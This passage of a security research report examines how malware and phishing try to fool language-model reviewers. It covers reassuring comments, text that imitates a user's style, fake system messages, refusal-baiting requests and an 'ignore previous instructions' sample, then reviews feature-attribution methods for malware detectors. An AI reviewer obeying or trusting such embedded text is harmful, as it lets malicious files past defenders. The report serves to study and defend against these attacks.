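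They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model. The probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's. In that last case, it gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. The model's internal activity therefore reflected the style of the text far more than its label. The researchers found the same pattern in other models, including for text that sounded like a user but was labelled as outside data.

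Style is a non-robust feature in this setting. It predicts who wrote the text in ordinary conversations, but anyone can imitate it. It also seems to affect behaviour strongly. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

Confusion about roles can't explain the effect of every misleading comment, though. Many comments give no instructions and only claim that the code is safe. A model could recognize such a claim as part of the file and still count it in the file's favour. A human analyst would ask why the script's author felt the need to reassure a reviewer.

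### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare hosts small customer programs called Workers. In March 2026, its researchers found Workers scripts containing thousands of lines of text, in several languages, reassuring automated reviewers. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. All the figures are the company's own, and it doesn't name the models.

The researchers took 100 scripts that they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing, and scattered between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments through each. They asked seven models whether each version was malicious, in 18,400 calls altogether. (Seven models and the stated 23 versions of each script would need only 16,100 calls, and Cloudflare doesn't account for the rest.)

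The models flagged an average of 67.3% of the unaltered scripts. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, but was 77.0% when they made up 1% to 10%, and about 98% to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can make a model more likely to judge a script harmless, while a great many make the attack easier to detect.

File size is another possible explanation, because the same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file. If each comment had 200 characters, for example, twenty of them would make up less than 1% only in a file of more than 400,000 characters. The under-1% group must therefore contain a higher proportion of large files than the full set, and the models missed most of the very large ones even without comments. Cloudflare also reports detection by file size, which allows a fairer comparison.

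| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Averaged over all 100 scripts, these figures give a detection rate of 66.8% with no comments and 66.9% with twenty, so persuasion had almost no overall effect. Scripts larger than 500 KB had an average detection rate of about 32% without comments, so a group weighted towards them would show a lower rate whatever the comments contained. Likewise, comments can most easily fill a quarter of a file when the file is small, and the models already caught 94% of the smallest files. The largest decrease in the table, 7.2 points, comes from three scripts. The 5.3-point decrease for files over 3 MB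 may be real, since it involves 33 scripts, but it is small compared with the effect of file size.

The comments did affect individual models, but in opposite directions. Adding twenty comments lowered the share of scripts flagged by one of the cheaper models from 90% to 67%, but raised another model's share from 65% to 75%. With 1,000 comments, the second model flagged 91%. An attacker who knew that a company used the first model could benefit from adding comments, but the same comments would make the second model more likely to detect the script.

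The language of the comments also affected one model's verdicts. It flagged 68% of scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% of those with 1,000 Russian ones, although the code and the reassurances were equivalent. An analyst learns nothing about what code does from the language of its comments, so the model was using that language much as an older detector uses a section name.

Higher detection at 1,000 comments may not reflect better judgement, because every script in the test was malicious. A model that flagged any script with a notice to AI reviewers would have scored 100%. Testing harmless scripts with the same comments would have shown how often the models raise false alarms. Some of the more advanced models also returned garbled text or refused to answer when there were 1,000 comments. Cloudflare left malformed responses out of its figures by share of comments, but a real system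 has to handle files that get no verdict.

### Dilution and missing code

The low detection rate for very large files, between 12% and 18%, has at least two possible causes. The harmful lines may lie beyond the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once, so the model never receives them. Or the model may receive them among so much ordinary library code that they have little influence on the verdict, which is dilution in the strict sense.

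Cloudflare says both happened, and that models missed harmful code even when the whole file fitted. But the context windows in its test held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so no model could read a whole file larger than 3 MB. The 12% to 18% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a model would do given the whole file. The large and small files were also different scripts, and may have differed in purpose as well as length. A cleaner test would add increasing amounts of harmless library code to the same script, and stop before the file exceeded the context window.

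*TRIAGE-CPG* suggests that length would be a problem even without an attacker. An ordinary program can contain hundreds of functions unrelated to its main purpose, so a system that inspects 40 functions out of 1,000 has to choose well. An attacker can make that choice harder by adding more unrelated functions.

At least one attacker seems to have deliberately tried to fill a model's context window. *GuardBreaker*, a report from the Slovak security company ESET, mentions a JavaScript package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. The phrase only had to take up space and didn't argue for anything.

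### What attackers have put in malware

Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text meant to influence an AI analyst. Fetterman, who reported the survey in October 2026, sorted them into four families. Talos reports that the most successful techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That rate is for runs of a model, and a security product may have other scanners that don't process the text.

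Attackers can reuse the text with almost no effort. The earliest family in the survey is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment, addressed to AI systems, that describes the script as a harmless calculation, but the code contains no such calculation. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. Talos traced one such technique to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

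Talos finds its samples by searching file metadata for traces such as embedded prompts and evasion text. The survey can show that these attempts exist and spread, but not what proportion of malware contains them, and it would miss any whose wording Talos didn't anticipate.

Earlier attempts had different aims and little visible success. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing instructions for AI models to ignore their previous instructions. This failed on the models the researchers tested. A year later, SentinelLabs found 38 fake system messages in Mac spyware that it linked to North Korea. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the messages described errors such as expired credentials and a lack of memory. They were apparently meant to make the analysis tool stop without reaching a verdict, rather than to obtain a favourable one.

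The comment ESET reported in September 2026 had a similar purpose. It appeared in a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine, and it asked for help building a nuclear weapon. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, and ESET thinks the attackers hoped a model would refuse and stop before it reached the harmful code. ESET did not show that the comment had fooled any product. A refusal helps the attackers only if the system then lets the file through. If the system instead sends the file to an analyst, the comment has drawn attention to the script.

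These comments are good evidence of intent. They don't affect how the program runs, and a conventional scanner doesn't treat them as instructions, so whoever wrote them presumably expected a language model to process the file.

### Hidden text in phishing mail

The evidence that attackers are targeting AI systems is weaker for phishing. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two messages with long passages that readers couldn't see. One was a false warning about cloud storage that included text from a genuine sportswear newsletter in font size zero. The other claimed to be about health insurance and included a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott think the senders wanted an AI system to mistake the messages for ordinary mail.

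Sublime's product flagged both messages, and its AI analyst identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade filters. Wescott told IT Brew that the company had not seen the tactic work, although it had found a few dozen distinct cases in one week. Bertiger and Wescott say the tactic could work if the hidden text were rich enough and the other signs of phishing were weak.

They call the tactic prompt injection, but neither passage contains an instruction. It is closer to the good-word attacks that Lowd and Meek measured. Cisco Talos has described scam emails that used the same kind of hidden text to confuse conventional filters, including their language detection. The newsletter and the novel may therefore have been aimed at language models, older filters or both.

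### Compared with detectors that count features

Unused imports can fool a classifier that statistically associates them with harmless files, but finding the right ones may take a substitute model or many queries. An attacker can instead add a comment addressed to an AI reviewer, which influences the model through its meaning. The model can understand the comment correctly and still misjudge the file, because it follows the comment as an instruction or trusts it as evidence. Anyone who can write a sentence can try this, although Cloudflare's results suggest that the same sentence may help the attacker with one model and backfire with another.

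Variable names and the language of a comment can also affect a language model's judgement, which indicates that these models share some of the older classifiers' weakness. None of these experiments tested a language model and a feature-based detector on the same altered files, so they can't establish which is easier to evade.

Defenders can spot injected text more easily than added imports, because each import looks ordinary on its own but a note to an AI reviewer is conspicuous. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect such text because it must be in plain language for the model to process it. They can search for it and treat it as evidence against the file. They can also remove comments before the model receives the script, a form of the preprocessing that Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

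This advantage is smaller when the text isn't in a comment. A program may need its strings to work, so software can't delete them all. Hidden text in email need not mention AI, so a search would have to look for signs of concealment, such as zero-size letters, which also appear in some legitimate mail. A malicious script inside a large web library may contain no suspicious text, because thousands of harmless scripts include the same library.

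## How feature attributions are computed and tested in security

Demetrio and colleagues used feature attribution to find that MalConv relied on file headers. A defender can also use it to find which features led a classifier to miss a malicious file or flag a harmless one. The attributions help only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, compare an input with altered versions of itself. They alter it differently, so they can give different attributions for the same prediction.

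### LIME: a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complicated classifier may behave almost like a weighted sum for inputs close to one another. LIME fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs around one input and presents the weights as the explanation.

For a text, LIME makes many copies, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if a copy still contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't. LIME then fits the simple model

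*g*(*s*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*s*ₙ

by choosing the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(*u*) × (*h*(*u*) − *g*(*s*))², summed over the copies *u*.

Here *h*(*u*) is the classifier's output for a copy, and π(*u*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy differs more from the original. A limit on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short enough to read.

The restaurant review from the earlier example scored +1.2. A copy without "wonderful" scores −0.8, and a copy without "salty" scores +1.8. With enough copies and no limit on the explanation's length, LIME would recover the classifier's own weights of +2.0 for "wonderful", −0.2 for "little" and −0.6 for "salty", because the invented classifier is a weighted sum. If a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully, although LIME can measure how badly the sum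 fits.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Testing accuracy did not reveal this spurious feature because the test posts came from the same collection as the training posts, but a person who saw the list of words could spot the problem immediately.

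### SHAP: an average over coalitions

Credit is harder to divide when features matter only in combination. Suppose a detector adds 3 to a file's score only if the file imports both a function for encrypting files and a function for contacting a server. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together.

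SHAP starts from the classifier's average score over the data, as if nothing were known about the file. It then reveals the file's features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. Each feature's change depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

Suppose half of all files import each of the two functions, independently of the other. A quarter of files then import both, so the average contribution to the score is 0.75. Revealing that this file imports one function raises the expected contribution to 1.5, a gain of 0.75, and revealing that it imports the other raises it to 3, a gain of 1.5. Each function comes first in half of the orders, so each gets the average of the two gains, 1.125. Together they account for 2.25, the difference between this file's 3 and the average of 0.75.

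In general, let *F* be the set of all *n* features and let *S* be a coalition, meaning any group of features that excludes feature *i*. Let *v*(*S*) be the expected score when only the values of the features in *S* are known. The attribution of feature *i* is

*A*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)], summed over every coalition *S*.

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that coalition comes before feature *i*, and the second is what feature *i* adds to the coalition.

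Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions plus the model's average output must equal its output for the given input, and a missing feature must get an attribution of zero. If a change to the model makes a feature contribute more, its attribution must not fall. These conditions make the attributions numerically consistent, but none of them concerns what a program does or whether a person can use the result.

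Exact Shapley values are usually infeasible to compute. EMBER has 2,381 features, and the number of possible coalitions of the other features, for any one of them, has 717 digits. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, samples coalitions and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the sum's coefficients estimate Shapley values. It also typically treats features as independent, which they rarely are in real files.

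### Integrated gradients: a path from a baseline

For a neural network, software can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each feature changes. The gradient can understate a feature's influence when the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the number of suspicious strings goes from 0 to 100, and then stays at 1. For a file with 200 suspicious strings, the gradient is zero, so a method that used only the gradient would assign the strings no influence.

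Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by moving gradually from a baseline *b*, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, to the real input *x*. They add up the gradients on the way:

*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*h*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) ÷ ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and in practice 20 to 300 steps are enough. In the example, the slope is 0.01 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so the average slope is 0.005. Multiplying by 200 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. Integrated gradients attributions always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score.

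Integrated gradients can still differ from Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. The Shapley method gives each number half because raising either one alone leaves the result at zero. They say that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, so when two methods disagree about a malware detector, neither is necessarily wrong.

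The choice of baseline matters too. A black image is a reasonable baseline for a photograph, but programs have no obvious equivalent. A vector of zeros is convenient, although no working program would have EMBER features that are all zero.

### The twenty imports again

For a linear scorer with independent features, SHAP reduces to

*A*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − the average value of feature *i*).

In the earlier example, an attacker lowered a score from +2 to −2 by adding twenty unused imports, each with a weight of −0.2. Suppose 10% of files contain each import. Each added import then has an attribution of −0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.18 in the altered file, or −3.6 for all twenty. In the original file, each missing import has an attribution of −0.2 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.02, because its absence is weak evidence of malice. The total therefore falls from +0.4 to −3.6, which matches the 4-point drop in the score.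 Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would give each added import −0.2, because it compares the file with one that has none of them.

SHAP thus shows exactly which features moved the score and by how much. But each import would get the same −0.18 even if the program called the imported function constantly, so someone has to examine the code to learn that the program never calls it.

Each import's attribution is also small. If the file had ten suspicious features with attributions of about +0.5, a list of the ten largest contributions would include none of the twenty imports that reversed the verdict. Comparing the explanations for the original and altered files would reveal the imports, but a defender usually has only the altered file.

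### Six methods on four security systems

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues tested how well explanation methods work on neural networks used in security. They rebuilt four systems. Drebin+ detects Android malware using the same kind of features as DREBIN, while DAMD uses the app's compiled instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF documents using 135 features, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in source code.

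The tests covered LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, LRP and LEMNA. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) works backwards through the network, dividing the classifier's score among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the input. LEMNA, which was designed for security, approximates the classifier near the input with a mixture of several weighted sums.

To measure accuracy, Warnecke and colleagues removed the features that a method ranked highest and recorded how much of the network's original score remained. If the explanation is good, the score should fall quickly. They also measured sparsity, which is higher when a method marks fewer features as relevant. For stability, they ran a method again on the same input and measured how much the top features overlapped. The table gives averages over the four systems.

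| Method | Needs access to the network's weights | Score remaining (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% |
| Plain gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% |
| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% |

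SHAP did worst on accuracy despite its mathematical guarantees, which apply to exact Shapley values and not to estimates from a sample. The methods with low stability all depend on random changes to the input, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies in LIME. Stability was worst for DAMD, where an app can have more than 500,000 features and two runs of SHAP shared less than 1% of their top 50. Warnecke and colleagues used only 500 altered copies per input for LIME and LEMNA. More copies would probably have helped but taken longer, and LEMNA already averaged about three minutes per explanation, compared with a fraction of a second for integrated gradients.

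LIME, SHAP and LEMNA sometimes produced no useful explanation. They rely on changes in the classifier's verdict when features are removed, but removing features from a harmless Android app rarely makes it look malicious. For about two-thirds of the apps in the Drebin+ data, too few altered copies changed category to support a reliable explanation. In one case, SHAP gave every feature of a harmless app an attribution of zero. An analyst who wants to know why a detector classified a file as harmless could therefore get no useful explanation.

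The fifth criterion was speed, and the sixth was whether an attacker can manipulate an explanation without changing the classifier's decision. Warnecke and colleagues judged the sixth from earlier research instead of testing it, and rated all six methods weak on it.

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" recommends integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) when the defender has the network's weights. Neither method works on the standard EMBER model, whose decision trees have no gradient. An outsider without the weights can train a copy of the network on its predictions and explain the copy instead. Explanations of the copies and the original shared about 70% of their top ten features for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+.

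Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out a weakness in the accuracy test. Removing features may create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They found no experimental test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or in the explanation.

A person also can't easily tell which explanation is right by reading it. In one piece of code, a call to the function memmove copied more data than the destination could hold. LIME highlighted this call, while integrated gradients highlighted an earlier call that filled the source with characters. LIME counted that earlier call as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, but the network may have detected the flaw for the wrong reason. Across VulDeePecker, the two methods had almost identical accuracy, with remaining scores of 0.571 and 0.574.

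### Artefacts in the training data

Warnecke and colleagues also examined the explanations as an analyst would and found several artefacts, which are features that influenced the verdict but had no evident connection to security. Drebin+ often treated the combination of touchscreen use, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet as evidence that an app was harmless, although malicious apps commonly have all three. Its evidence for malice made more sense and included permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges.

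VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs. It also cut every piece of code to 50 tokens, sometimes removing information that a person would need to find the flaw. For DAMD, by contrast, the highlighted instructions belonged to malicious functions, such as one that intercepted text messages and phone calls. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that all four systems relied on artefacts, but they don't describe any in DAMD.

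For Mimicus+, integrated gradients was used to find the most influential features, and the documents containing each one were counted. The table shows four of these features.

| Feature | Counted as evidence of | Harmless documents | Malicious documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | Harmlessness | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| JavaScript | Malice | 6.0% | 88.0% |
| Trailer sections | Malice | 89.3% | 97.7% |
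| Average position of pages | Malice | 100.0% | 100.0% |

JavaScript lets a document run code, so a person would also consider it suspicious. However, Warnecke and colleagues think an attacker could evade the detector by avoiding or disguising the JavaScript. The trailer is a standard part of a PDF's structure, so its presence is little indication of what the document does.

The last row is odd because the presence of a feature found in every document cannot separate the two classes. The baseline may explain this result. If Warnecke and colleagues used a vector of zeros, which they give as an example, integrated gradients would give a nonzero attribution to any feature that is present and has a nonzero weight, even one that every document has. For a linear scorer, SHAP would give that feature zero because its value never differs from the average. Some apparent artefacts may therefore come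 partly from the explanation method.

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, trained another network on the same kind of PDF features and compared the ten features that each of eight methods ranked highest. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, gave identical lists. LIME shared only one feature with them, and none with a method that replaces features and measures the change in the output. Only LIME and plain gradients included any count of JavaScript in their top ten. Integrated gradients ranked the position of images first and left JavaScript out, although Warnecke and colleagues had found JavaScript dominant with the same method. The networks and settings differed, so both results may be right, but a defender shouldn't assume that the features that influence one PDF detector also influence another.

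Even a faithful explanation cannot show whether fonts are rare in malicious documents generally or only in this collection. Finding out requires testing documents from another source, but the explanation suggests which features to check.

### Why an altered file got through

An evasion rate measures the share of altered files that fooled a detector, but it does not show which alterations were responsible. To identify them, Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, attacked several models and used attributions to explain the new predictions. They then checked whether each changed feature now counted towards the wrong label or still supported the right one.

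Five of the malware detectors used 1,549 features of how Windows programs behaved in a test environment, such as which system functions they called. Two others used EMBER's features. The attacker knew the features but not the model, and kept adding to a malicious file's feature vector until the verdict changed. The explanations came from LIME. In a second version of the attack, the attacker first used LIME to choose which features to change.

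| Features and model | Accuracy before | After first attack | Changes that backfired | After guided attack | Changes that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, neural network | 96% | 6.1% | 33.0% | 0% | 14.2% |
| Behaviour, logistic regression | 95% | 21.8% | 38.9% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Behaviour, single decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Behaviour, random forest | 96% | 18.6% | 60.7% | 0% | 51.3% |
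| Behaviour, extra trees | 96% | 16.3% | 54.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| EMBER, decision trees | 97.3% | 56.1% | 7.5% | 27.2% | 2.7% |
| EMBER, neural network | 93% | 12.1% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.7% |

(A change "backfired" if LIME counted it as evidence for the correct label.)

Across these models and an image classifier, an average of 36% of the changes in the first attack backfired. In 45% of the altered inputs, half or fewer of the changes helped the attacker. Amich and Eshete conclude that an evasion rate alone can give a false sense of how effective an attack is.

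That conclusion depends on counting changes and ignoring their size. Suppose an attacker makes ten changes to a file that scores +2. Six raise the score by 0.1 each, and four lower it by 1 each. Most of the changes backfired, but the score still falls to −1.4 and the file gets through for the reason the attacker intended. Adding up the attributions of the changed features would give a better diagnosis.

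Amich and Eshete call the random forest, which combines many decision trees, the most robust of their models to single changes, because more than 60% of those changes backfired. But the guided attack reduced its accuracy to zero even though half of the changes still appeared to backfire. The trees may respond to combinations of features that LIME's weighted sum cannot represent, in which case the percentage reflects LIME's limits as much as the model's strength.

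Logistic regression allows a cleaner check of LIME because its score is linear in the features. If LIME had identified the direction of every weight correctly, none of the guided changes should have backfired, but 6% did. Amich and Eshete attribute such remaining errors to LIME's limited accuracy and stability.

The guided attack also suggests that publishing explanations can help attackers. LIME needs only a model's outputs, and it helped the attacker against every model in the table, though hardly at all against the EMBER neural network. The researchers changed feature vectors rather than programs, so some of the feature combinations may be impossible to build into a real program.

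### Using attributions to detect attacks

If an adversarial example changes non-robust features and leaves most others unchanged, its attributions should look unusual. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) used this idea to detect attacks in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, then trained a second network on these values to distinguish ordinary images from attacked ones.

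In one example, Fidel and colleagues altered a photograph of a car so that the classifier labelled it a cat. Ordinary photographs of cars had five distinctive rows in their pattern of attributions. The altered photograph kept two of these rows and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. The researchers speculate that the remaining rows correspond to robust features of cars.

On two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of about 97%, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked image got a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 97% of the time. AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold. Detection can also vary considerably with the type of attack. Fidel and colleagues report that an earlier detector, which did not use attributions, caught 99.1% of images from one attack with 0.2% false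 alarms, but 91.6% from another with 4.8% false alarms.

Bhusal and colleagues tried a simpler method, rejecting images whose attributions were spread beyond a threshold. One measure of spread detected 93.6% of attacked images on MNIST and 82.9% on CIFAR-10, while another detected 82.4% on MNIST and 93.5% on CIFAR-10. If the tests contained equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, the reported precision (the share of rejected images that were attacks) implies false-alarm rates between about 0.3% and 17%.

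Even the lowest false alarm rate could be too high for a security product. Suppose a mail provider scans a million attachments, 1,000 of which are adversarial examples. A detector with 93.5% recall and a 0.35% false alarm rate would flag 935 of them, along with about 3,500 ordinary attachments. The detection results also come from images and may not hold for programs.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Zhang and colleagues that searches for an input that the network misclassifies but whose explanation stays close to that of the original. The recall of a detector that looks for unusual attributions means little unless the detector can withstand this kind of attack. Warnecke and colleagues call recent defences based on explanations "totally ineffective", citing Nicholas Carlini's 2019 test of one called AmI. AmI is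 a different defence from the detector built by Fidel and colleagues, so Carlini's test does not settle how that detector would do.

### Features inside the network

Fidel and colleagues attributed predictions to neurons because a neuron can represent a larger pattern than a single pixel can. The same approach could make a malware detector easier to understand if an internal feature represented something like compressed code, which would otherwise show up only across hundreds of byte counts. But a single neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns because of superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used on image classifiers, are meant to separate them.

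A useful test would find these features in a security classifier, name each one, and then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the verdict changes as expected from its name. The security studies above did not do this. Some research from 2025 and 2026 may have, but this report does not examine it.

A network's internal features cannot recover information that the extraction software discarded. If the network receives only a list of imported functions, it can at best guess whether the program calls one of them based on which other functions are listed, and an attacker can add those other imports too.

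## How attributions mislead, by accident and by design

Malware authors often pack a program by compressing or encrypting its code, which the program then unpacks when it runs. Packing raises the file's entropy, evens out its byte counts and hides most of its readable strings, so several of a detector's features change together. But SHAP reveals features one at a time, so it needs a rule for filling in the rest. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that different rules give different explanations of the same verdict, and that none of these explanations describes what the malware does.

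### Two rules for a missing feature

Suppose SHAP has revealed a file's entropy but not its byte counts. Interventional SHAP fills in the byte counts from other files, whatever their entropy. Conditional SHAP uses only files that match on the features already revealed. If *S* is the set of revealed features, the two expected scores are

interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[*h*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)], with *X*_rest drawn from all files;

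conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*h*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S].

The first rule can produce combinations of features that no file could have. For example, it might keep a packed file's entropy of 7.8 bits per byte but fill in byte counts from an ordinary program in which 60% of the bytes are zero. With that many zeros, a file's entropy can't exceed about 4.2, even if all the other byte values are equally common. The detector still returns a score, but its training included nothing like this combination, so the score may mean very little.

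Mohseni and colleagues prove that if two groups of features depend on each other, mixtures made from two different files are distributed differently from real files. They also describe the mixtures as combinations that no real program would have, but the proof doesn't establish this, because dependence may only make some combinations rarer. They measured how strongly the groups of features were related, but not how many of the mixtures were impossible.

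In EMBER's 2018 edition and in BODMAS, another public collection of Windows programs, byte counts, strings and entropy were correlated, more strongly in BODMAS. For EMBER2024, Mohseni and colleagues measured how much information about the verdict two feature groups provided together, beyond what each provided alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the headers, the imports, the digital signature and the directory of the file's parts. They conclude that the older collections contain mostly duplicated information and EMBER2024 mostly information that depends on combining groups. But correlation can't detect information that depends on combinations, so the older collections may contain plenty of it too.

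### One signal shared among several features

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible files, but it can give credit to features that the detector ignores. Suppose a detector uses only entropy, but its feature vector also contains a measurement based on byte counts and another based on strings. Each of the three can be calculated exactly from either of the others. The detector's average score is 0.3, and it gives a packed file 0.9, so there is 0.6 of credit to assign. Conditional SHAP divides this equally, giving 0.2 to entropy and 0.2 to each of the two features the detector doesn't use.

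SHAP reveals the three features in all six possible orders. Whichever comes first determines the entropy, so the expected score rises from 0.3 to 0.9 straight away and the other two add nothing. Each feature comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets 0.6 × 2/6 = 0.2. With *m* equivalent features, each comes first in 1/*m* of the orders and gets

*A* = (*h*(*x*) − E[*h*(*X*)]) ÷ *m*.

Entropy's credit has fallen by two-thirds, although the detector has not changed. Interventional SHAP would give entropy the full 0.6 and the other two features zero, because replacing a feature that the detector ignores never changes its score.

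The three attributions still add up to 0.6, so an analyst who knew that the features were equivalent could combine them. But in a ranked list, an unrelated feature with an attribution of 0.3 would now come first, even though it has half the influence of entropy. With ten equivalent features, each would get only 0.06 and might not appear on a short list, like the twenty unused imports whose individual attributions were too small to notice.

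Features of real files are rarely exactly equivalent. For example, a file's byte counts determine its overall entropy, but files with different byte counts can have the same entropy. The equal split is therefore a limiting case, and partly related features share the credit less evenly.

### Credit that changes sign

A loose statistical relationship is enough for an unused feature to get some credit. Suppose the detector uses entropy and ignores whether a file has a digital signature. If SHAP reveals the signature second, nothing changes, because the entropy has already fixed the score. If it reveals the signature first, the expected score moves to the average for signed files. Each order accounts for half of the attribution, so for a signed file

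*A* = ½ × (E[*h*(*X*) | signed] − E[*h*(*X*)]).

Suppose a detector doesn't use signatures and its average score over all files is 0.5. In one collection, most signed files are ordinary programs with low entropy and an average score of 0.3, so the signature gets an attribution of −0.1. In another, most signed files are compressed installers with an average score of 0.7, so the signature gets +0.1. An analyst could wrongly conclude from the first result that a signature lowers the detector's score, and from the second that it raises it.

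Mohseni and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen, but they don't report one in a real detector. They present their measurements of dependence as support, but those measurements show only that the features are related. A reversal also requires the relationship to change direction between collections. That seems plausible for malware, since attackers change their tools and researchers collect files in different ways, though it may not be common.

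A defender who saw the −0.1 might remove the signature from the feature vector and find that the detector behaved exactly as before. Interventional SHAP is safer for deciding what to remove, because it gives no credit to unused features. Conditional SHAP is more useful for studying the data, for example to find which other properties go with a high score. Mohseni and colleagues cite a paper by Chen and colleagues that describes this as a choice between being true to the model and true to the data.

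### The duplicate-feature test

To test the credit-sharing formula, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to the 2018 EMBER data. They used two kinds of decision-tree detector, one built with LightGBM and the other with XGBoost. Both ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99.0% of the time.

In the simplest version, each of 20 features had one copy, so the formula predicted that the originals would lose half their credit. With LightGBM, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, while the copies received 2.262. When the researchers varied the number of copies up to 100, the loss mostly stayed between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%.

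XGBoost gave much less stable results. Groups of features lost 37.9% of their credit on average (median 28.9%), but some lost more than 80% and others briefly gained credit. Mohseni and colleagues had kept the detectors fixed and accuracy stayed the same, so they conclude that only the explanations changed.

Mohseni and colleagues never say that they retrained the detectors after adding the copies, but their explanation of the results suggests they did. They attribute LightGBM's steady loss to the trees using only a few of the copies, and XGBoost's swings to the way the program breaks ties between identical features when it builds a tree. A tree can't use a feature that was added after the program built it. By "fixed" they may mean that the settings and the accuracy stayed the same.

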